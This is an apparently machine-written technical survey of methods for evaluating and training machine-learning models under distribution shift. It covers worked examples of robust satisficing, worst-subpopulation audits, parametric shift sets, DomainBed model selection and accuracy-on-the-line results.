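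The difference lies in the type of shift. People with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of a high income in California and Puerto Rico, and validation data from California do not reflect that change. Changes of this kind were the main cause in at least 80% of 169 pairs of populations with a drop in accuracy of more than eight points. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the test population helped a great deal.

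In 2026 Liu and colleagues published an extended version of the benchmark, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, with 45 methods, 172 pairs of distributions and about 90,000 configurations. Performance depended more on the type of model and the way of selecting hyperparameters than on the uncertainty set or its radius. A developer with limited time should therefore compare, say, a linear model with an ensemble of decision trees before refining the radius. Better data can matter even more. In the 2023 version, adding a variable for how well people speak English cut the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1.

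### Setting an acceptable loss instead

Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a target $\tau$, the expected loss that a developer is willing to accept on the training distribution $p$. It then looks for the model whose loss rises most slowly beyond the target as the distribution moves away. The rate is the model's fragility:

$$\kappa_\tau(\theta)=\max_{q\ne p}\frac{R_q(\theta)-\tau}{d(q,p)}$$

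If this is negative, the fragility is zero. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, point out that fragility bounds the expected loss at every distance from the training distribution at once. At distance $\epsilon$, the expected loss is at most $\tau+\kappa_\tau\epsilon$.

Suppose the adversary in the invented case can change only the majority and minority shares, and we measure distance with KL divergence. A and B then have the following fragilities.

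| Target error | Fragility of A | Fragility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.20 | infinite |
| 12% | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0 |

B fails the first target because its average error is already 10%, but it is clearly better at a target of 12%, so the choice of target determines which model ranks higher. For an even split between the groups, at a distance of 0.83, the bound is 46% for A and 15% for B, compared with actual errors of 37% and 15%. The calculation also requires group labels. If an adversary could reweight individual errors, A would have the lower worst-case error at every radius, so its fragility could never exceed B's.

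Cetinkaya and colleagues use fragility to combine several trained models into one. Their adversary changes the proportions of the classes, so they need only class labels. When the target is just above the average loss, the fragility is approximately

$$\kappa_\tau\approx\frac{\tfrac12\times\text{variance of the class losses}}{\tau-\text{average loss}}$$

A model with similar losses across classes therefore has low fragility. In the reported experiments, the method outperforms Group DRO and other robust baselines on four text datasets, including CivilComments. The bound covers only changes in class proportions, but the shift in CivilComments also involves which identities the comments mention.

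A target is easier to state than a radius because it is in the same units as the loss, whereas few developers could say what a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 means for their data. The data also limit the target's range. A target below the lowest achievable average loss is impossible to meet, and one above a model's highest class loss gives that model a fragility of zero. But a target contains no more information about the coming shift than a radius does. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that for convex problems, a target and a radius can be matched so that both methods make the same decision, which makes choosing a target an indirect way of choosing a radius.

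Li and colleagues compared DRO with robust satisficing when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, so DRO can use the size as its radius. They simulated a shop that orders two products before demand is known, with 500 random directions of shift. DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. They had to restrict the adversary to shifts in average demand, because DRO with an unrestricted Wasserstein ball gives the same decision as ERM on this problem at any radius.

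If the developer knows the direction of a shift but badly underestimates its size, robust satisficing can do better than DRO. For example, if a model's fragility is 40% of the maximum rate $L$, the theory favours robust satisficing when the estimate is below 60% of the true distance. In a simulation with ten stores and rising demand, robust satisficing had lower costs than DRO after a large underestimate. After an overestimate, the result depended on the price of advance orders. When they cost 5 per unit and emergency orders cost 30, DRO bought far too much and did worse than both robust satisficing and ERM. When advance orders cost 20, DRO was more cautious and could have lower costs than robust satisficing.

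## Estimating the worst case of a finished model

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually cannot retrain it with a different uncertainty set. It can only audit the finished model, often with labelled data from a single source, and estimate how much worse the model could do if the data distribution shifts. Some methods estimate accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled data collected there, but an auditor may not have such data.

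When an adversary can freely reweight individual examples, ranking models by worst-case 0-1 loss is the same as ranking them by average error. A useful audit therefore limits the adversary to changes that someone can describe, such as a change in patients' ages or in how often doctors order a test.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Suppose two models are each wrong on 14% of patients. The patients fall into four strata by age and by whether a doctor ordered a blood test.

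| Stratum | Share of patients | Error of the uneven model | Error of the even model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, no test | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 60 or over, no test | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Under 60, test | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 60 or over, test | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Suppose the adversary can choose any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, but can select patients only by age and testing. It can take part of a stratum, but only at random, so it cannot pick out the errors. For the uneven model and $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary takes all the older tested patients and half of the younger tested ones, which gives an error rate of $(0.1\times0.50+0.1\times0.20)/0.2=0.35$. This is the CVaR of the strata's error rates, whereas free reweighting takes the CVaR of the individual losses.

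| Size of the worst subpopulation | Uneven model, by stratum | Even model, by stratum | Either model, free reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, introduced this measure for treatment effects. A treatment can help on average and still harm a large part of the population, so they asked how small a subpopulation could be before a study's conclusion failed. They assume that outcomes for people with the same recorded characteristics do not differ between populations. Auditing a model requires the same assumption. If older tested patients at the next hospital are harder to diagnose than those in the data, the true error can exceed the estimated worst case.

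The choice of attributes matters as much as the choice of $\alpha$. The even model looks safe when the adversary can use only age and testing, but suppose all its errors are on patients from one clinic, who make up 14% of every stratum. If the adversary can also use the clinic, the error rate on the worst 20% is 0.70. Adding attributes can only raise the worst-case error rate, and if they include the input and the label, the adversary can again reweight the data almost freely.

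In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) suggest choosing $\alpha$ based on the size of a known group. In data on the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest group defined by race and an age of at least 50 makes up 5% of patients. An audit at $\alpha$ = 5% then covers every group of that size that the attributes can define. Without such a group as a guide, an auditor can set a limit on acceptable loss and report the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst-case loss stays within it. With a limit of 0.25, that $\alpha$ is 40% for the uneven model, while the even model stays within the limit at any $\alpha$.

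### Holding some variables fixed

In the calculation above, the adversary made patients older as well as testing more of them. That is the wrong question if the auditor wants to know what happens when doctors change their habits but the patients stay the same. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, therefore divide the variables into three sets. The distribution of the fixed variables $Z$ stays as it is. The shifting variables $W$ may change their distribution given $Z$. Everything else follows from $W$ and $Z$ as before:

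$$P(V\mid W,Z)\;P(W\mid Z)\;P(Z)\quad\longrightarrow\quad P(V\mid W,Z)\;Q(W\mid Z)\;P(Z)$$

The adversary must now take the same fraction of patients at every value of $Z$. With age fixed, the worst 20% must contain 12 percentage points of younger patients and 8 of older ones, because 60% of all patients are under 60. For the uneven model, the adversary chooses only tested patients in both age groups, and the error rate is $(0.12\times0.20+0.08\times0.50)/0.2=0.32$. Keeping the age distribution fixed lowers the worst-case error rate by three percentage points.

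### Estimating the worst subpopulation from data

An auditor can count the errors in each of four large strata. But when there are many attributes, or continuous ones such as age in years, hardly any two patients are alike, so the auditor can see each patient's loss but not the expected loss of similar patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate that expected loss with a second model.

1. Split the audit data into several parts and set one aside.
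2. On the other parts, fit a regression that predicts the audited model's loss from $W$ and $Z$. Call its prediction for example $i$ $\hat\mu_i$.
3. Find the threshold $\hat\eta_i$ that a fraction $\alpha$ of the predicted losses exceed among examples with the same $Z$.
4. On the part set aside, select the examples above their thresholds ($\hat h_i=1$, otherwise 0) and compute
$$\hat R_\alpha=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat\eta_i+\frac{\max(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i,0)}{\alpha}+\frac{\hat h_i}{\alpha}\,(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)\Big]$$
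5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The first two terms average the predicted losses in the tail. The third corrects this average by the difference between actual and predicted losses. Suppose the regression predicts an error of 0.40 for the older tested patients and 0.22 for the younger tested ones. Without the correction, the estimate for the worst 20% is 0.31. The actual error rates are 0.50 and 0.20, so the correction adds 0.04 and the estimate becomes 0.35.

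If exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples exceeds the threshold at each value of $Z$, the predictions cancel and $\hat R_\alpha$ is the average actual loss of the selected examples. The regression's predicted losses can then be wrong as long as it selects the right examples. This helps explain why the estimate can converge at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, with valid confidence intervals, even when the regression itself converges more slowly.

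The method tends to underestimate the worst-case loss when the regression misses something, because, apart from sampling error, any wrong selection of the same size has a loss no higher than the true worst case. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a heavily regularized regression may smooth over a small region with high loss. In a comparison of two models, the one whose failures are harder to predict from the attributes will look more robust than it is.

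Li and colleagues dispute the proof, arguing that Subbaswamy and colleagues wrongly treat the threshold as a separately estimated quantity. Li and colleagues recompute it when averaging the predictions. The disagreement should rarely affect an audit much. When no variables are fixed and the selected fraction is exactly $\alpha$, both formulas reduce to the same average.

Sample size is a larger concern. With 10,000 patients, the estimate of 0.35 for the uneven model's worst 20% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The worst 1% contains only 100 patients, so an estimated error rate of 50% among them has a standard error of five percentage points, even if the auditor knows which patients to select.

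### A sepsis model and a satellite-image model

Subbaswamy and colleagues audited a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let how often laboratory tests were ordered vary. The hospital ordered tests for 11% of patients, while a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, ordered them for 23%. When the worst subsample was 39% of the data, its testing rate reached 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on it was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

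The agreement is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the hospitals differed mainly in the variable that the audit allowed to shift. The researchers also needed to know the second hospital's testing rate to decide which $\alpha$ to look at. Only 2.1% of patients in the first hospital's data had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate. An audit of missed cases might have given a different result.

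The same audit compared this model with one designed to withstand changes in test ordering. The second model did better on small subsamples, but the difference was significant only at sizes of 10% or less. An auditor who expected nothing worse than the change between the two hospitals would have had little reason to prefer the second model.

Li and colleagues used the method to choose among models for the satellite images in *WILDS*, where accuracy in Africa had fallen sharply on later images. They compared three networks pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with CLIP WiSE-FT, which adapts a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images. One of the ImageNet models used ERM, another used IRM, which penalizes features whose best classifier differs between domains, and the third had a different architecture. They audited the models using only images from before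 2013 and defined subpopulations by metadata such as location, year and cloud cover.

| Model | Log loss, older images | Log loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

The IRM model had the lowest average loss on the older images. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as $\alpha$ shrank, and it also did best on the later images. The audit could not guarantee this result, because reweighting images from before 2013 cannot produce an image from 2016. The comparison also has only four models, and Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier work had found it robust. Differences in confidence explain part of the result, since the ERM model's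 accuracy on the later images is only three points below CLIP's but its log loss is much higher.

### Shifts described by a few parameters

The worst 20% of the uneven model's patients, with age held fixed, had all been tested. The audit therefore assumed that a hospital could test everyone, which may never happen, and readers can't tell this from the 20% figure alone. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a more extreme case, in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. With disease status held fixed, the worst subpopulation of any size below 27% consists of healthy patients who were all tested and sick patients who were never tested. These patients can fill a 20% subpopulation, so the method allows a testing policy that no doctor would follow.

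Their alternative is to describe the shift itself. If $\eta(z)$ is the log-odds that a patient with characteristics $z$ gets a test, the shifted probability is

$$P_\delta(\text{test}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\eta(z)+\delta)}}$$

A single $\delta$ changes the testing rate for everyone, while separate values for sick and healthy patients let the two groups' rates change independently. The auditor limits the size of $\delta$, and the resulting distributions form the uncertainty set, which the paper calls a parametric robustness set. An auditor can translate $\delta$ into a testing rate and ask a doctor whether that rate is plausible.

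Every distribution in the set is a reweighting of the data, so likelihood ratios can estimate the loss for any given $\delta$. But large ratios make the estimates noisy, and searching for the worst $\delta$ is hard when there are many parameters. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the original distribution by

$$R_\delta\approx R_0+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

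Both $g$ and $H$ are averages over the original data. For a single $\delta$ that affects everyone, $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and testing among patients with the same $z$. An efficient algorithm can then find the worst $\delta$ within a given distance of zero.

The uneven model, with $z$ as the age group, has a $g$ of 0.05 and an $H$ of about 0.022. The approximation works well for moderate shifts and fails for large ones.

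| $\delta$ | Share of patients tested | Actual error | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.255 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.291 | 0.388 |

The last approximate figure is impossible, because testing everyone gives an error of only 0.32. An auditor should recompute the loss at the chosen $\delta$ by reweighting, and distrust the result if the two figures disagree.

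The main experiment is only partly based on real data. Thams and colleagues trained an image generator on CelebA so that they could produce new faces after a shift and measure the true accuracy. The audited model predicted gender, and 31 parameters controlled how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depended on age, gender and each other. Within a distance of 2, the worst shift they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average over 100 simulated audits, while the approximation predicted 86.3%. Within a distance of 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points.

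A direct search with likelihood ratios found weaker shifts. It predicted 82.1% accuracy under these shifts, but the actual accuracy was 88.9%. The search favoured values of $\delta$ where noise made the model look worse than it was, much as picking the best of many checkpoints favours lucky scores. A more thorough search can therefore make an audit less accurate when its estimates are noisy.

These audits cover only the variables that someone recorded and allowed to shift. In the CelebA experiment, the relationships between attributes changed, but faces with the same attributes kept the same distribution of images, so the uncertainty set did not include shifts such as those caused by a new camera.

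### The smallest shift that breaks a model

Stability evaluation finds the smallest shift that raises a finished model's loss to a set limit. The larger this shift is, the more stable the model. Like robust satisficing, the method starts from a loss instead of a radius, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers more intuitive.

Suppose the limit in the running example is an error rate of 25% and the adversary can change only the shares of the four strata. The smallest shift that brings the uneven model to this limit has a KL divergence of about 0.25 and raises the share of older tested patients from 10% to 35%. No such shift exists for the even model. If the adversary can instead reweight individual errors, a divergence of 0.04 is enough to bring either model to the limit.

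Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let the adversary change the examples as well as their weights. For a limit $r$ and weights $w_i$ that average 1, a simplified version of their measure is

$$\min_{x',\,w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\theta_1\,w_i\,\|x_i'-x_i\|^2+\theta_2\,(w_i\log w_i-w_i+1)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i',y_i)\ge r$$

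The first term penalizes altering inputs, for instance through measurement errors, and the second penalizes reweighting. Labels can't change. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, only reweighting remains, as in the earlier measure from *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022). With 0-1 loss, this special case again ranks models by average error. If $\theta_1$ is finite, the measure also depends on how far each correctly classified example lies from the point where the model would get it wrong.

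Blanchet and colleagues compared ERM, adversarial training and tilted ERM, which gives extra weight to high losses, on California census data. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Adversarial training was the most stable when altering inputs carried a small penalty, and tilted ERM was the most stable when reweighting did. Both were more stable than ERM. The same pattern appeared in data on health insurance and on Brazilian COVID-19 patients.

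The result confirms that the measure responds to the two kinds of shift, but each method performed best on a test that closely resembled its own training objective. The census comparison also used an extreme limit, a log loss of 3.0, whereas a model that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Models could rank differently at a limit that matters to actual users. Namkoong and colleagues add that evaluating stability against a large deterioration takes more data, which is a statistical reason to avoid extreme limits.

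A variant that allows only one input to change showed that the indicator for American Indian was among the inputs to which the census models were most sensitive. A later check of accuracy by race found that a neural network with 82% accuracy overall had only 72% accuracy on the racial group where it did worst. Adversarial training on that indicator alone raised worst-group accuracy more than training on all the racial indicators did.

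### Shifts in directions the data never varied

An audit cannot measure performance in situations missing from its data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will do in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Labelled data from several sources widen the range of situations that can be covered. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) build a set of possible labels for each source and return their union. The union contains the right label at the promised rate for every source, and therefore for every mixture of them, but the resulting sets are larger. The guarantee does not extend to a hospital whose data are not a mixture of the sources.

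Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out what can still be known beyond that range. They study linear prediction from several training environments that differ by shifts in the inputs. Hidden factors may affect both the inputs and the outcome, so an ordinary regression can learn the wrong coefficients. Comparing environments identifies the true coefficients only in the directions in which the inputs shifted.

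Suppose a model has two inputs, of which only the first shifted during training. The training environments determine its true coefficient, which is 0.6. Kostin and colleagues assume a limit on the length of the vector of true coefficients. If the limit is 1, the second coefficient can be anything from −0.8 to 0.8, and every value in that range fits the training data equally well. If the second input shifts in use, with a mean squared size of 1, a model that gives it the coefficient $\hat b$ when the true one is $b$ has an additional squared error of $(b-\hat b)^2$. Two invented models that both use 0.6 for the first input have the following losses.

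| Coefficient on the second input | Loss before the shift | Lowest possible loss after it | Highest possible loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.94 |

The ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from the data which model is more robust. The worst case is partially identified, meaning that it has a definite value but the training data narrow it down only to a range. Kostin and colleagues compare models by the upper end of this range, which they call the worst-case robust risk. By that measure, the model that ignores the second input is better. The other model would be better if the shift had a mean squared size below about 0.29.

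Their general formula for a model with coefficients $\beta$ is

$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^S-\beta)^\top M\,(\beta^S-\beta)+R_0(\beta)$$

Here $R_0(\beta)$ is the loss before the shift. The middle term covers directions that varied in training, where $\beta^S$ contains the coefficients that the data reveal, and $M$ and $\gamma$ describe the shift. The first term covers new directions, where $\gamma'$ is the size of the shift, $R^\top\beta$ is the part of the model that depends on these directions, and $C_{\ker}$ is the largest possible size of the unknown coefficients (0.8 in the example). Once $\gamma'$ is large enough, the best model does not use the new directions. Its loss still grows with $\gamma'$ unless $C_{\ker}$ is zero.

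Kostin and colleagues tested the methods on single-cell measurements of gene activity. In each of 28 problems, the task was to predict one gene's activity from that of three related genes. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which experimenters had switched off one of the three input genes. In the first test, all cells had the same gene switched off as in training, and anchor regression and DRIG, two methods that protect against the shifts seen in training, had the lowest errors. In the other tests, some cells had a different input gene switched off, and both methods did worse than ordinary least squares. The method that minimizes the worst-case robust risk did better than all three, and its lead grew with the share of such cells. This method assumes a linear model and a limit on coefficients that cannot be estimated from the data. The reversal between least squares and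 the two older methods was observed in the test errors, so it depends on neither assumption.

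## Testing on environments held back from training

A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can hold one hospital back, train on the others and measure how well the model does on the one held back. The result reflects all the differences between the hospitals, including those nobody recorded. But the developer still has to choose hyperparameters without using the held-back hospital's data, and researchers studying new methods long handled this step inconsistently or did not report it.

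### Three selection rules in DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, each divided into environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every environment had served as the test. For each method, they tried 20 random hyperparameter configurations and chose among them by each of three rules.

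1. **Validation data from the training environments.** Set aside a fifth of each training environment, pool these parts and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
2. **Leaving one environment out.** For each configuration, train one model per training environment, leaving that environment out, and measure the model's accuracy there. Keep the configuration with the highest average and retrain it on all the training environments. This assumes that training and test environments are draws from a common distribution of environments.
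3. **Limited access to the test environment.** Keep the model with the highest accuracy on a validation sample from the test environment. This is oracle selection, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one query for each of the 20 configurations and no early stopping.

The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL and MMD train a network to produce similar features in every environment, and Group DRO treats the environments as its groups.

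| Method | Training environments | Leave one out | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

None of the eight specialized methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. Their ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% compared with 84.5%. They suspect that ERM did well because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and they note that other methods might gain from the same changes.

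Colored MNIST accounts for most of the gap between the first two rules. The colours of its digits predict the label differently in each environment, and ERM's accuracy on it fell from 52.0% to 34.2% under leave-one-out selection. Without this dataset, ERM's averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. Colored MNIST has only three environments, so after one is hidden for the test, each leave-one-out model is trained on a single environment, where the relationship between colour and label doesn't change. Such a model poorly represents one trained on two environments.

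The selection rule can also decide which method scores best. On Colored MNIST, IRM and ERM had similar accuracy when selection used the training environments (51.8% and 52.0%), but IRM did better when it used the test environment (70.2% against 58.5%). IRM could produce a better model, but a developer without test data would not have selected it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

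### Results from 2025 and 2026

The way papers select models has changed little since then. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses validation data from the training environments, while *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results selected with data from the test environment. Their scores are not comparable, since switching from training-environment to test-environment data for selection raised ERM's score by about two points in DomainBed.

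Newer methods report higher averages. The table shows accuracy on PACS by test environment, as reported in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). SAGM looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and DynMoE sends each image through a subset of its subnetworks.

| Method | Art | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches | Average |
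|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2 | 76.0 | 95.9 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| DynMoE | 89.0 | 81.2 | 98.9 | 71.7 | 85.2 |
| SAGM | 87.5 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 81.0 | 86.4 |

SAGM is 2.6 points ahead of this ERM but only 0.7 ahead of the ERM in DomainBed, because the baseline varies between papers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 80.8% accuracy for ERM on cartoons, almost five points higher than in the table. DynMoE beats ERM on average but does worse in its weakest environment (71.7% compared with 76.0%), so a developer who cares about the worst case would prefer ERM.

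*DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation across test environments as well as the usual average. This reveals models that perform unevenly, although a model that does equally badly everywhere also has a low standard deviation.

The choice of network can matter more than the training objective. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains over ERM of two to four points on three datasets when all methods train only the parts added on top of the same frozen network. When the whole network was trained and PACS photographs were the test environment, the new method reached 95.0% accuracy and ERM reached 95.1%. Photographs are the easiest environment in PACS, so there was little room for a difference.

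*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It extends DomainBed's kind of controlled comparison to models that combine several types of input.

### What a held-out environment supports

A good result in a held-out environment supports a claim about other environments drawn in the same way. The number of environments limits how precise that claim can be, however many images each contains. In the 2025 results, ERM's accuracies on the four PACS environments were 84.7%, 80.8%, 97.2% and 79.3%. If these styles were a random sample of styles, the average of 85.5% would have a standard error of about four points. The much smaller errors reported with such averages measure only how much results vary when the same experiment is repeated.

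Comparisons between two methods are more precise, because both are tested on the same environments. In the table above, SAGM beats ERM by an average of 2.6 points across environments, with a standard error of 1.0. DynMoE's average lead over ERM is 1.4 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is no evidence that it would beat ERM on a fifth style.

A claim about the worst case is harder to support. Suppose a developer tests one finished model at $k$ hospitals, and these and the next hospital all come from the same random process. The chance that the next hospital is worse than every one tested is at most

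$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the test hospitals and a new hospital are drawn independently from the same population, there is a 20% chance that a model will do worse at the new hospital than at all four test hospitals. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 test hospitals. The calculation applies only if the same model is tested at every hospital. DomainBed trains a new model for each test environment, so its averages describe a training procedure rather than a model someone could deploy.

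Every selection made on the test environment weakens the claim. As with lucky checkpoints, the best of 20 configurations that are equally good on average tends to score too high at the test hospital, by about 5.6 points if each one's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of three points. Collecting more images there would not help, because the chosen configuration really is better at that hospital, but its advantage disappears at the next one.

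This is why DomainBed limits each method to 20 queries, but a dataset that many research groups use for years still receives far more than that. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding random noise to the reported accuracy as another way to keep the test data reliable for longer.

Researchers can also develop a selection rule on one dataset and test it on others. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) used PACS to fix part of its rule for choosing among 51 checkpoints per run, then applied that part unchanged to 360 runs on two other datasets. The method of combining the scores had not been fixed by then, so the paper treats the comparisons that depend on it as exploratory.

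### Accuracy on the line

Selecting on data from the training environments would be enough if accuracy there predicted accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data, using the probit scale for both axes. This scale turns an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1.

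On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line, which explained 99.7% of the variation for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for the satellite images in *WILDS*, where the score after the shift was accuracy in the worst region. Changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it. On these shifts, ordinary validation accuracy ranks models correctly, and a robust training method helps only if it lifts a model above the line.

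Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset in *WILDS*, was an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% at a new hospital. The task has two classes, so 50% is chance level, and validation accuracy at the training hospitals could not show which models would do well at the new one.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The data form two round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation $\sigma$, one for each class. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and moves their centres by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a linear classifier's accuracy $a$ before the shift and $a'$ after it satisfy

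$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}(a')-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a)\Big|\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever the classifier measures, so it does little harm. Take $\alpha=\gamma=1$, $\beta=\sigma$ and 10,000 dimensions. A classifier with 95% accuracy keeps at least 94.7% with a probability of 95%. If an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction, accuracy falls to 74%.

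The theorem therefore covers shifts that arise independently of the models. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models can break the linear relation, so a close linear fit on natural shifts is no evidence about the worst case over an uncertainty set.

### Agreement on the line

Checking whether models' accuracies fall on a line requires labels from the new environment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement between models instead, which can be measured on unlabelled data. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs to which they give the same label. For neural networks, whenever accuracy before and after a shift fell on a line, agreement between pairs of models did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to convert a model's validation accuracy into an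 estimate of its accuracy in the new environment.

The table applies their fitted lines to a model with a given accuracy before the shift. $R^2$ is the share of variation that a line explains.

| Shift | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | Before the shift | After, by accuracy line | After, by agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 95% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 95% | 83.5% | 87.6% |
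| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 80% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 60% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | | no clear line | no clear line |

Baek and colleagues report that their method's average error is at most two percentage points on datasets where the line holds. The agreement line gives the higher figure in all four of these cases, so the estimates tend to be optimistic. On Camelyon17, the weak fit for agreement would have given a developer reason not to rely on validation accuracy, even without any labels from the new hospital.

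Agreement between models does not reveal a mistake they all make. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label for 90% of digits in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in the third, while shape predicts it for 75% in all three. Models that use only colour agree perfectly in every environment. If they are trained on the first two, where their accuracy is 85%, someone relying on their agreement would expect similar accuracy in the third, where it is 10%.

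### When better validation accuracy means worse accuracy elsewhere

The same digits show how the relation can reverse. Suppose a model follows colour on a random fraction $\lambda$ of the digits and shape on the rest. Its accuracy is $75+10\lambda$ percent in the two training environments and $75-65\lambda$ percent in the third. For each point gained on the validation data, accuracy in the third environment falls by 6.5 points, so selection by validation accuracy picks the model that does worst there.

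Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such reversals also occur outside constructed problems. They argue that earlier studies could miss these reversals because networks trained in the usual way tend to rely on the same features. A collection of such networks may contain no model that gave up some validation accuracy to use more stable features. A study that keeps only the models with the highest validation accuracy also discards the evidence of a trade-off.

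A strong line describes only the models in the collection, and a method that makes networks use different features can produce a model far from the line. Before relying on validation accuracy, a developer should include some models trained this way in the comparison.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

A hospital that adopts a model soon has thousands of new images, even if nobody has labelled them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence on such data. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the labelled validation images. The method finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.62. If only 78% of the new hospital's images exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.

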